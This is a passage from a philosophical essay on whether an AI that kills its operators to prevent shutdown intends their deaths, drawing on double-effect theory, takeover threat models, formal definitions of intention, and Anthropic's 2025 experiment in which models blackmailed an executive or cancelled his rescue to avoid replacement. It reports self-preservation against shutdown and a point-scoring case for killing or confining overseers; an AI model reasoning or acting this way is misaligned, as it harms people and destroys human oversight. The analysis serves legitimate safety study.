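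Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found similar results with another pair of stories built the same way. According to a summary of *Norms and the Knobe effect* (2011), later studies found the same pattern in other languages and cultures and in children as young as four.

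The chairman's plan has the same structure in both versions. He wants profit and expects an effect on the environment, but that effect doesn't help produce the profit. So the structure of his plan can't explain why the answers differ so much.

The 82% of people who said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally may not have thought he was *trying* to harm it. Doing something intentionally may not be the same as intending it as a means. Bratman, for example, thinks that the tactical bomber doesn't intend to kill the children, but he doesn't deny that the bomber kills them intentionally.

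The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gilbert Harman with noticing the pattern in 1976 and raises the concern that "intended" is open to the same influence. It describes someone who turns a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track with a workman on it. Some people may want to say that this person intends the workman's death, but that someone who turns the trolley to save five people only foresees it. The death does not help either plan succeed. If people describe the two cases differently because they disapprove of one, they can't use the description to explain their disapproval.

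The same could easily happen with AI. An AI that expands its factories without caring what happens to people nearby closely resembles the chairman. If people react to it as they did to him, most will say that it killed those people intentionally, though their deaths contributed nothing to the factories. They would presumably say the same of an AI that poisoned its operators. People would then be using "intentional" to mark both acts as terrible, and no one could tell from the word whether an AI had set out to do something to its victims.

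Approval could distort the label in the other direction. Suppose an AI gasses hijackers to keep them from an aircraft's controls, and only their deaths stop them. Observers who are glad of the result may call the deaths a side effect, even if the plan matches version A step for step. Someone classifying an incident could check for this by imagining the same plan serving a goal they approve of and seeing whether they would still use the same label.

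There could still be facts about intention even if people's judgments about it are biased. But the experiments weaken arguments that rest on what people would ordinarily say, especially Chappell's proposal. If our shared understanding of what someone did already includes our disapproval, then using it to decide what an AI intended comes close to the backsolving that Delaney ruled out.

### Scanlon on what intention is for

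Even if we could correct for this bias and knew every detail of the AI's plan, Scanlon would still doubt that its intentions determine whether it acted permissibly. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, quotes Scanlon's example of an air force commander who proposes a raid to the prime minister. The raid would destroy a munitions plant and kill some civilians, whose deaths would probably weaken public support for the war. If the commander asks whether the raid is permissible, Scanlon thinks it would be absurd for the prime minister to answer that it depends on whether the commander would intend those deaths or merely foresee them as a useful side effect.

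Scanlon distinguishes an act's permissibility from what he calls its meaning, which is the significance of the agent's willingness to do it for their particular reasons. He also treats blame separately, as a change in one's relationship with someone because of what their conduct shows. He thinks intention bears mainly on meaning and blame, though in some cases an act's meaning affects whether it is permissible. Markoč allows no such exceptions and argues that what we intend is never in itself a reason why we may or may not act.

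In the shutdown case, Scanlon's view seems to give the right answer about permissibility. The AI is not permitted to kill its operators to finish its project, and we can conclude this without settling what it strictly intended. His account of blame also applies to AI fairly easily. People can stop trusting a system, or refuse to run it again, without deciding whether it is capable of guilt.

Defenders of double effect have replied to Scanlon. According to Wołk, Ralph Wedgwood objects that Scanlon attacks only an absolute version of the doctrine and fails to distinguish an agent's intention from the agent's motivation, which includes desires, emotions and beliefs. Wołk thinks the second objection is misplaced and that Scanlon's own scheme would survive even if his attack on double effect failed. Moschella (2023) argues that critics like Scanlon take the principle out of the moral theory it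 belongs to and then find it arbitrary. That may well be true, but people who don't accept that theory still need a reason to think that intention matters.

Stuchlik bases the doctrine on solidarity with other human beings. In a phrase Kaufman quotes, Stuchlik says the terror bomber wrongs his victims because "he comes out against them". Kaufman finds solidarity too vague to support the doctrine. He points out that a utilitarian could say solidarity means counting everyone's happiness equally, which gives no special weight to intended harm. Kaufman prefers the Kantian rule against using people merely as means.

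Stuchlik's idea has an advantage, though, when the people killed are obstacles. An AI that kills its operators to keep them from reaching the switch has no use for them, so it is awkward to say that it uses them, but it does come out against them.

Schwenkler also objects to solidarity on the grounds that the reason not to kill noncombatants intentionally is simply that they are innocent people, not that killing them would fall short of some moral standard. That seems to be what a decent person would have in mind. But that reason alone counts equally against killing people with waste heat, so a defender of double effect still has to explain why intending the deaths is worse.

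Someone who agreed with Scanlon on all of this could still find the word "intended" useful, because it helps predict what an agent will do. In Bratman's account, as Di Nucci presents it, the terror bomber's intention guides his planning and actions. He has to work out how to kill the children, including when to attack and which bombs to use. He rejects a troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate them. If he learns in mid-air that they have moved to another school, he follows them there. The tactical bomber does none of these things, and we can describe this difference without judging which pilot acts worse.

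An AI that intends to keep its operators from the switch will likewise plan around their shifts and look for them if they move to a second control room. An AI whose machines merely endanger people on a building site won't follow them when they leave, so evacuating the site would protect them. These predictions help much less in telling whether the AI in version A strictly intends its operators to die or only to be incapacitated, because in either case it will go after anyone who can still reach the switch.

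## How much harm stopping human interference requires

The accounts of intention differ on the shutdown case but share the assumption that the AI needs only for its operators to be unable to interfere. This assumption about what would work could be wrong. A real AI might find that it can protect its project without hurting anyone. It might also find that people recover, escape and build rival systems unless it makes them permanently powerless, and that killing them is the practical way to do that.

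The amount of harm needed to stop human interference matters even on the strict view, which counts as intended only what the AI's end requires. An AI that needs to keep one password from ten people intends very little harm. But if it needs humanity never to have a say in anything again, it intends something terrible, even if it intends no deaths.

### Three ways of losing power

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI systems could disempower people:

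- AI systems might dominate people, which means having illegitimate power over them. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. It isn't always illegitimate, since a basketball coach has power over a team that has agreed to be coached.
- People might lose the power to live well, because they could no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or build meaningful lives. Bales calls this "incapacitation", but it is a much greater loss than being unable to interfere with an AI.
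- Humanity might lose its influence over how civilisation develops, which Bales calls disenfranchisement.

People could suffer one of these losses without the others. Bales imagines AIs that take the rest of the galaxy and leave Earth to humanity. People on Earth could live well and run their own affairs but would have no say in most of what civilisation became.

Bales thinks an AI can gain power without taking it from anyone, and that the opposite view confuses two meanings of "power". Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to seek power in the sense of the ability to get things done, which one agent can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients can do more as well.

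Power over people comes at someone's expense, but an AI needs a further reason to want it. Bales offers two: people can work for the AI, and if left to themselves they might switch it off or build a competitor. In Quinn's terms, controlling people for their labour is opportunistic, while controlling them to stop them switching the AI off is eliminative.

### How little might be enough

Bales suggests that an AI might make humanity harmless by denying people a few dangerous technologies. Governments already do something like this with nerve gas, which hardly anyone may own, and most people never notice the restriction. An AI guarding against a rival might need to control only the supply of advanced chips and the largest data centres. People would lose their say over a very important technology, but they could go on working and raising children much as before.

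Whether so little would be enough depends on the AI's goal. A trading system might have what Bales calls a narrowly scoped goal, such as advising on one purchase within the next minute, or a broadly scoped one, such as making as much money as possible with no limit on when or how. A system that pursues a broad goal hard enough has a reason to respond to very small threats, because even a minor interruption slightly reduces what it achieves. It might therefore suppress interference that a more modest system would ignore. Bales treats it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop such goals.

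The AI in the shutdown case is nearer the narrow end, because its project will finish. For an AI with a broad enough goal, "only incapacity" could mean that nobody can ever again do anything that might slow it down. A defender of the strict view could still say that this AI intends no deaths, but it would intend all three of the losses Bales describes.

Bales also points out that AI systems have these reasons to control people only within a middle range of ability, which he calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weak AI can't control people, while a very strong one can do their work better itself, and they pose little threat to it. If AI improves gradually, some systems should pass through this range, but people might lose power only temporarily, because an AI that no longer needed to control them might leave them alone. The range could also be empty, if any AI able to control humanity would already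 be so capable that people were neither useful nor dangerous to it.

The shutdown case falls inside the range because it assumes that the operators can stop the AI and that the AI can stop them. Above the range, people could still die, because an AI that seeks every available resource may take what they need to live, even if they pose little threat to it. So if Bales is right, obstacle removal is mainly a danger from AIs that people could still defeat, while the most powerful systems would be more likely to kill as a side effect.

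Even inside the range, force may not be the AI's best option. Bales compares AIs with nations, which often do better by trading with a neighbour than by invading it. People would fight back against an AI that attacked them, using any other AI systems they controlled. If several powerful AIs were competing, people could ally with some against others. An AI might avoid these risks by paying people to work for it and giving them a reason to keep it running.

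A common retort is that humans don't trade with ants, because ants have nothing we want and we could simply take it if they did. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) considers this explanation broadly wrong. A commenter on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* makes a more troubling comparison, to colonial powers that took over other people's countries while fighting one another. He expects competing AIs to cooperate against humanity in a similar way. But European conquerors often depended on local allies, at least at first, so the comparison also gives some support to Bales.

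### When powerlessness is the goal

A less hopeful argument considers humanity as a whole rather than a few operators. Suppose an AI could make humanity permanently unable to determine its own future, just as chimpanzees can't determine theirs because humans decide how much forest to leave them. This would help with almost any goal the AI might have, because it would remove the most likely source of interference and free enormous resources. An AI that plans well will pursue something useful if it believes it can succeed and would lose little compared with what it would gain. A sufficiently capable AI would meet both conditions, so it would try to disempower humanity.

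This argument brings in death only at its last step. Killing everyone is a simple and effective way to prevent interference, and an AI that doesn't depend on human labour has no obvious reason to keep powerless people alive.

For Bales, by contrast, an AI might gain power over people if several uncertain conditions hold, and it might be satisfied with rather little power. In the case considered here, the AI aims to make people generally and permanently powerless. An AI that reasoned this way would intend a very grave harm as a means, and its defenders could not say that it wanted only a month without interference to finish its work.

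The argument has a weakness, though. Acting against people is easy for the AI only if they can't resist much, but in that case the AI gains little by preventing their interference. Its remaining reasons would be to take resources, which it could want regardless of what people might do, and to guard against some later threat, such as a rival superintelligence.

The last step also conflates having a reason to kill people with having no reason to spare them. If keeping people alive but powerless worked just as well as killing them, an AI with no concern for them would be indifferent between the two, and we couldn't predict from the argument which it would choose. To predict that the AI would kill people, one has to show that killing them takes less effort or is more reliable than keeping them powerless.

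### Killing people or guarding them

Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to kill people than to monitor them for attempts to build a rival, because people are clever and would do their best to defeat the surveillance.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this for very powerful AI, but not for weaker AI, in a comment under Soares's post. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. He also thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

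Carl Shulman, another researcher, answered the point about surveillance by arguing that a powerful AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that the guards could also run the places where people lived. He thought this would take little energy compared with what people use to stay alive, and that the AI would only have to make more copies of security systems it already used everywhere else.

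Keeping humans alive and under guard seems to require few physical resources. A person needs about 100 watts to live, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. The Sun gives off roughly 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so humanity would need about two parts in a thousand trillion of its output. If the guards used as much energy again, an AI that could harvest the Sun would still be using far less than a trillionth of its supply.

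Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the same 800 gigawatts in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI would need some reason to give up even a negligible amount of energy. Most people could easily afford enough sugar to feed the nearest anthill, but they don't buy any for the ants. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that leaving Earth alone would take extra work. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a moving gap for sunlight to reach Earth, and aim the collectors' waste heat carefully to avoid cooking the planet.

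This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that people would be safe just because sparing them would take few resources. It doesn't show that killing them is a good way to stop interference. Most of it concerns deaths that nobody plans. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". His argument about rivals is different, because in it the AI kills people because of what they might do.

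*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes the opposing argument that AIs may well keep humanity alive, though permanently without power, if this is "trivially cheap and completely safe to ensure". Christiano and Shulman make a good case that an AI with its own industrial base would need few resources to keep humans alive. Whether doing so would also be safe for the AI is harder to judge, because that depends on how much people could still do.

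The disagreement between Soares and his critics is partly about timing. An AI that has only just escaped human control has no guards or power stations. People can still reach its computers, and killing them might be the only way to keep them out. After it has built its own industry and defences, it could guard people easily, but by then they could hardly threaten it. Soares's claim is therefore most plausible for the weaker AI. For the stronger one, the claim depends on whether people under constant watch could still build something dangerous. I find Shulman's answer to that question more convincing.

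Timing also affects whether an attack would succeed. A Lawfare response to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book lists whether the AI would win among the questions they haven't settled, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. An AI that is unsure of winning has to count the consequences of a failed attack as a reason not to kill.

### AIs that still need people

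An AI that runs on human-built computers depends on people to maintain the power supply, replace broken parts and manufacture new chips. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares accept in their book that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first.

An AI may depend on the people best placed to stop it, such as a technician who keeps a data centre running and can also cut its power. If the operators in the shutdown case maintained the data centre, killing them could end the AI's project just as a shutdown would. The AI would do better to deceive them, pay them, or lock them out of the controls while they carried on with the maintenance.

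An AI that needs human labour has a reason to spare people, but perhaps only for a while. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)* (Dineen, 2026), a student's summary of part of the book, describes a comparison with horses, which people looked after in large numbers until machines replaced them. The AI would also prefer automated infrastructure, because people could switch off any infrastructure they run.

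### Greenblatt's guesses

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, has tried to put numbers on his three routes to mass death, assuming that a takeover has happened. He describes his work as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the figures are one informed person's guesses.

| Route to deaths | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
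| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 8% | 4% | No separate guess |
| Taking and keeping power, if industrial expansion has not caused extinction | No separate guess | 5% | 25% |

The rows overlap, so they can't simply be added. Greenblatt guesses that the overall chance of extinction is 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected death toll is roughly half of everyone alive.

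His figure for industrial expansion depends on how likely AIs are to care a little about human survival. He puts this at about 85%, either because they would have some concern of their own or because others, such as aliens, might reward them for sparing people. He then gives a 20% chance that a small concern wouldn't be enough. For example, the AIs might be extremely impatient or locked in an industrial race with one another. They might also never get round to sparing people, as people often neglect their own very minor priorities. This leaves about a 70% chance that a small concern exists and is enough. He raises the chance of survival a little further because some AIs might care much more.

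A reader who commented on the notes accepted the structure of this argument but put the chance that AIs would care even a little about humans at no more than 10 to 15%. If that estimate is right, industrial expansion would be expected to kill many more people. Expected deaths from the takeover itself would change much less, because Greenblatt never expected slight concern for humans to prevent those.

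Obstacle removal belongs in the last row of the table, which also covers other deaths, including those from failed attempts to take power. Since Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, this row accounts for the deaths of at most about a fifth of humanity on average, compared with 30% for industrial expansion. Even this is very uncertain, as Greenblatt says the takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. He expects more deaths if the AIs are weak, because they would be less confident of winning without killing people. But he also thinks an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies for a time.

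Christiano gave roughly a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, and he thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die. Sparing people might require almost no sacrifice from AIs as a group, but an AI that expanded a few days faster than its competitors could end up with a much larger share of the total resources. Many of the resulting deaths would be side effects of a race between AIs, even though they would happen during a struggle for power.

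Such guesses also change quickly. Another commenter on Soares's post started with a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and later reduced it to around 20%. None of these numbers is very reliable. Greenblatt and Christiano both expect weaker AIs to have more reason to kill people who might stop them, and that shared expectation is more useful than the numbers.

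### The shutdown case in numbers

A simple calculation shows what an AI gains by killing its operators. The numbers below are invented. Suppose that finishing the project is worth 100 points to the AI, and that the operators have a 30% chance of stopping it if it does nothing. If an action leaves a chance r of being stopped and costs c points to carry out, its value to the AI is:

V = 100 × (1 − r) − c

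The last column of the table shows how many points the AI would have to subtract for the operators' deaths before it preferred each option to killing them.

| Option | Chance of being stopped | Cost | Value | Concern for life needed to prefer it to killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30% | 0 | 70 | More than 28 |
| Lock the operators out | 5% | 4 | 91 | More than 7 |
| Disable them for a time | 10% | 1 | 89 | More than 9 |
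| Kill them | 1% | 1 | 98 | – |
| Confine them permanently without injury | 1% | 1 | 98 | Any at all |

An AI with no concern for the operators would rather kill them than lock them out or temporarily disable them. Carrying out either killing or temporary disabling loses the AI the same number of points, so the 9-point difference between them comes entirely from the risk of being stopped, since disabled operators might recover before the project ends.

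Permanent confinement scores exactly as high as killing, although nobody dies, so death itself adds nothing to the score. The AI benefits from the operators staying out of the way, and if the project has an end date, they only need to stay out of the way until then. A drug that reliably kept them asleep until the project was finished would also score 98, if using it subtracted 1 point and left the same 1% risk. If death were reversible, so that killed operators had the same chance of returning in time as disabled ones, the score for killing would fall to 89.

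The table supports the premise that the AI only needs its operators to be incapacitated. But it doesn't show what an AI that killed its operators would intend, since every number in it is consistent with the view that the AI chose killing as its means.

It is also an assumption that killing and confinement have equal value for the AI. Soares would say that confinement is harder and less reliable, and for a weak AI he may be right. If confinement used up 6 points and left a 4% risk of interference, its value would be 90, and the AI would do better to lock the operators out. For the powerful AI that Shulman describes, killing and confinement would be almost exactly equal in value.

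Killing the operators is only 7 points better than locking them out, and other facts could easily remove that advantage. If the operators' colleagues noticed the deaths and raised the chance of a shutdown from 1% to more than 8%, the lockout would be better. The lockout would also be better if the AI still needed the operators to do work worth more than 7 points. And if the operators had less than a 2% chance of stopping the project in the first place, the AI would do best to leave everything as it was.

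### How much concern for life would help

If the AI can confine its operators as easily and reliably as it can kill them, the slightest concern for their lives is enough to save them. Christiano and Greenblatt have this situation in mind when they say that a tiny concern could protect people from a very powerful AI. When the lockout is the best alternative to killing them, a tiny concern is not enough, because the AI has to value the operators' lives at more than 7% of its whole project. Greenblatt counts a concern as large if it exceeds a thousandth of what an AI cares about, which here would be a tenth of a point.

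The number of points the AI must subtract for the deaths also grows with the stakes. Suppose the project is worth 1,000 points instead of 100 and everything else stays the same. The lockout is now worth 946 points and killing the operators is worth 989, so the AI prefers the lockout only if it subtracts more than 43 points for the deaths. An AI with a broad enough goal could therefore care about its operators a good deal and still kill them for a small improvement in its chances of success.

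But an AI need not weigh lives this way. Bales mentions that training might give AI systems restrictions on the means they use, like a person's refusal to kill whatever the benefit. A commenter on Soares's post similarly expects that AIs trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of other beings and leave people alone simply because they are there. An AI that ruled out killing would choose another option from the table, whether the project was worth 100 points or a million. But people would have to trust the restriction to hold in situations the AI never encountered in training.

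An AI that cares about human life might spare the operators but still deny them their freedom. In the table, an AI that cares only about keeping people alive will confine them permanently, because confinement is worth 98 and the lockout 91. It would prefer the lockout only if it also valued their liberty at more than 7 points. The confinement causes no injury, but the AI would dominate the operators in Bales's sense, and they would probably lose much of their power to live well.

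Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website, that most ways an AI could care a little about humans would turn out badly for them. An AI might preserve people but edit them to suit its tastes, or keep them in a simulated world where the first person to master it could rule forever. Greenblatt also notes that an AI with a tiny concern for people might keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans.

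## How to tell what an AI system intended

The scores in the shutdown case show why an AI might prefer to kill its operators, but not which results it was trying to bring about. To identify those results, we need a definition of intention that fits software, and computer scientists haven't agreed on one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this an open problem and cites Shoham and Leyton-Brown, who described the attempt at a formal definition as "the road to hell" in their book on multi-agent systems.

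*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that researchers can test on working systems. The definition gives definite answers about the shutdown case, but those answers depend on how researchers model the case.

### Results that would make the action pointless

Roughly, an agent intends a result if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that result been certain to happen anyway. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

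More exactly, the definition compares the agent's action with another it could have taken. The agent intended a result if the other action would become just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to produce the result too.

Ward and colleagues add two refinements. The first lets a set of results count as intended together, because people often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax. The set counts only if no smaller set would be enough, which excludes the newsletter the charity also sends her. The second refinement ties intentions to circumstances. A spy who steers enemy submarines towards minefields intends them to go east only when the mines are in the east.

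In symbols, the central condition is:

E(U | π) ≤ E(U | π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it)

Here π is the policy the agent followed, π′ is one it could have followed instead, U is how well things go by the agent's own standards, and E is the average over possible circumstances. Y is a set of results. The agent intends the results in Y if the condition holds and would fail for any smaller set of results or circumstances.

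One of their examples is close to the shutdown case. A robot has to fetch coffee, so it gets beans, works the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off before it has finished. It intends each step, because it would skip any step that was certain to happen anyway. The robot doesn't have to be conscious for this to hold. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes the definition as "behavioral rather than mentalistic".

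### Two diagrams of the shutdown case

A causal diagram joins variables with arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend a result only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to that result, and from the result to something the agent values. Such a path makes it possible for the agent to intend the result but doesn't guarantee that it does, so we still have to check the condition above.

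The two lethal versions of the shutdown case look like this:

- Version A: action → death → incapacity → goal
- Version B: action → incapacity → goal, and separately action → death

Suppose that finishing the project is worth 100 points to the AI, that acting against the operators loses it 1 point, and that they will certainly stop the AI if it does nothing. In version A, killing them is worth 99 points and doing nothing is worth 0. If the operators were certain to die tonight anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 points, and the AI would have no reason to kill them. It therefore intends their deaths and, by the same reasoning, their incapacity.

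For version B, suppose first that the deaths come after the project has ended. If the operators were certain to die at that point whatever the AI did, they could still reach the switch tomorrow, so doing nothing would still be worth 0. The AI therefore doesn't intend their deaths. The theorem about routes gives the same answer, because no arrow leads from death to the goal.

These verdicts match FitzPatrick's on his two self-defence cases, and the definition produces them without any notion of closeness. That would be a considerable achievement if the diagrams simply recorded facts about the case.

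The refinement about circumstances has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose the AI kills its operators as a precaution, when there was only a 30% chance that they would have stopped it. In the other 70% of circumstances, their deaths make no difference to the project, so under the full definition the AI intends the deaths only where the operators would have interfered. Yet it has the same beliefs and does the same thing in every circumstance. A burglar who shoots a watchman in case he raises the alarm intends to shoot him, whether or not the watchman had noticed anything.

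### How the choice of variables changes the answer

In version B, the deaths might also come early. Suppose the operators plan to shut the AI down tomorrow, and it uses a poison that causes paralysis that would last for months but also kills them within an hour. Death would also prevent them from using the switch, so the diagram needs another arrow, from death to incapacity. If something else were certain to kill the operators within the hour, the AI would not need the poison. The definition therefore implies that the AI intends their deaths, even though the paralysis alone would have protected the project.

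The definition seems to be mistaken, because it treats anything that could have replaced a person's reason for acting as though it were that reason. Suppose a woman takes a pill for a headache, knowing that it will also send her to sleep, and that sleep alone would have cured the headache. If she were certain to fall asleep anyway, she wouldn't take the pill, but it doesn't follow that she took it in order to sleep.

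*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a different test, on which an agent intends the effects without which it would regard its action as a failure. This test does better with the pill and the poison, because the woman would still count her action a success if she stayed awake without a headache, as would the AI if the operators were paralysed but alive. But it has Bennett's difficulty in version A, because it doesn't specify whether operators who had not died would have been in a coma or on their way to the switch, and the AI's action fails only in the second case.

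Version A also has more than one possible diagram. A defender of the strict view could replace "death" with two variables, "unable to act until the project ends" and "unable to act afterwards". Only the first leads to the goal, so the AI intends only the first. Someone else could use a single variable, "operators removed", for both death and incapacity. The AI then intends to remove the operators, but nothing in the diagram determines whether it intends them to die.

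| How someone draws the case | Does the AI intend the deaths? |
|---|---|
| Version A, with death leading to incapacity | Yes |
| Version A, with death split into an earlier and a later incapacity | Only the earlier incapacity |
| Version B, with deaths after the project ends | No |
| Version B, with deaths early enough to stop the operators by themselves | Yes |
| Either version, with one variable for "operators removed" | No separate answer |

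The problem of closeness returns because, before the mathematics can be applied, someone drawing a diagram has to decide whether death and incapacity are one variable or two, and which way the arrows run between them.

### Whose diagram counts

Ward and colleagues say that the chosen diagram should represent the agent's own beliefs. They use a well-known example about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over.

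If the principle is right, the number of variables in the diagram depends on whether the AI's own planning distinguished killing the operators from disabling them, not on the choice of the person drawing it. This helps because part of the dispute becomes a question about how a particular system works. But Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models, which are trained to produce text, rely on a stable causal model at all. There may be no correct diagram for a system that lacks one.

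Work on the logic of intention supports the idea that what an agent intends depends partly on how it divides up a problem. *Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) treats intentions as answers to a question about what to do. For example, a traveller might decide to go to the stop that serves both buses and trams without deciding which to take. The paper also argues that a person can intend one thing without intending another that she knows is equivalent. In one example, a citizen knows that the monarch always spends her taxes on official ceremonies, so she pays her taxes exactly when she pays for ceremonies. She intends to pay her taxes, but she doesn't intend to pay for ceremonies.

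An AI in version A may likewise know that, given its options, the operators will be out of action if and only if they are dead. If Khaitovich and Özgün are right, knowing this doesn't settle whether the AI intends both. They explain the tax case by saying that the citizen has no control over how the monarch spends the money. That explanation fits the AI badly, because the AI controls whether the operators die.

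### Necessary means in the law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. In his account, an agent that directly intends a final result also directly intends any intermediate results necessary to reach it. An English court applied this idea in 1960 to a man who had bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The man wanted only the exposure, but the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

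Whether this requirement covers the deaths in version A depends on what "necessary" means. The deaths weren't necessary for finishing the project, because a lockout might have worked, but they were necessary for the method the AI chose. The bribery case favours the second reading, since corruption can be exposed without paying a bribe. If so, the law supports the view that the AI intends whatever it picked as its means, and would give little support to McMahan's narrow conception. In version B, the deaths aren't necessary on either reading, at least if the operators are already paralysed.

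The law has a second category of intent, called oblique intent, for side effects that the agent knows are almost certain. In an example from Finnis and colleagues, a man who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths. Ashton points out that this holds even if the bomb is unreliable, because the passengers will almost certainly die if his plan works. In England, oblique intent can be enough for murder.

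By this standard, an AI that knew its poison was lethal would intend the deaths in both versions. So would an AI that knew its factories would certainly boil the oceans. Oblique intent is therefore useful for deciding who is answerable for a death, but it can't replace the distinction between intended and foreseen harm, because by design it counts some foreseen harm as intended. Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to direct intent for this reason.

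Ashton's definition of direct intent is rather broad. It applies if the agent aimed at the result or could have done something less likely to cause it. Taken literally, the second condition means that the aircraft bomber directly intended the passengers' deaths, since he could have stayed at home, and few cases would be left for oblique intent. Ashton defends this condition as a reflection of how courts infer aims from conduct. It seems better as a rule of evidence than as a definition, since an AI that didn't use a working lockout may only have been careless.

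### Trying the definition on real systems

Nobody can observe an AI's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues offer a second version of their definition that depends only on behaviour. A researcher arranges for some result to happen whatever the system does, then watches whether the system changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system always does the best it can in the altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

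In one test of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 told him to take the aspirin. This change in advice once help was coming is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him emergency help. In another test, GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

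The same method can show that a system didn't intend something it regularly achieved. One AI learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the AI, it still ran to the end, so it hadn't been running to collect the coin.

In a third, less successful test, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or the mention may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

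Telling an AI in something like the shutdown case that the operators will die tonight anyway removes a possible reason for killing them, but it also draws attention to death. Either effect could change the AI's behaviour, and the difficulty of telling which one did is a serious practical problem for testing.

### The trapped executive

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran an experiment that resembles the shutdown case. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers placed 16 leading language models in simulated companies. Each model handled email on its own, and many had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The models then learned from company messages that an executive called Kyle planned to replace them. In the best-known scenario, they also learned that he was having an affair, and most of them tried to blackmail him.

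In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen. This set off an automatic call to the emergency services, which the model could cancel. According to VentureBeat, the ability to cancel alerts was meant for drills.

On average, the models cancelled the alert about 60% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 94% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 65%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

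The models wrote out some reasoning before they acted. In one run, DeepSeek-R1 called stopping the alert "severe" but wrote that "it guarantees the executive cannot execute the wipe". In another, GPT-4.5 wrote that stopping the emergency dispatch was essential "to prevent Kyle's rescue". Neither passage names the death of Kyle, the executive, as a goal, although both models plainly treated their actions as grave.

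A defender of the strict view could cite these passages, since the models apparently cared about what Kyle could do and not about whether he lived. But someone who thinks the models chose his death as their means can answer that "cannot execute the wipe" is just a euphemism for his being dead. The passages also come from single runs selected for publication, so they don't show how often models reasoned this way.

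PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* quotes another line from GPT-4.5's reasoning: "Kyle intends harm to critical American interests". Kyle was an executive replacing some software, but the line casts him as an aggressor, much like the attacker in Aquinas's account of self-defence.

By Ward and colleagues' definition, a model that cancelled the alert to avoid being replaced intended Kyle's death, because if he had been certain to die anyway, it could have let the alert through and kept its position. It also intended that nobody rescue him and that he be unable to act. We can't tell from the scenario which of these outcomes mattered most to the model, because they all occur together. Being locked in might have been enough to stop Kyle from replacing the model, even if the air had lasted.

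### Limits of the experiment

Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". Salib points out that the researchers designed these scenarios to leave the models few options besides accepting replacement and harming someone. In some, emails showed that other employees had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. We can therefore learn little from the rates about what models would do if they had an easy alternative, the subject of version C.

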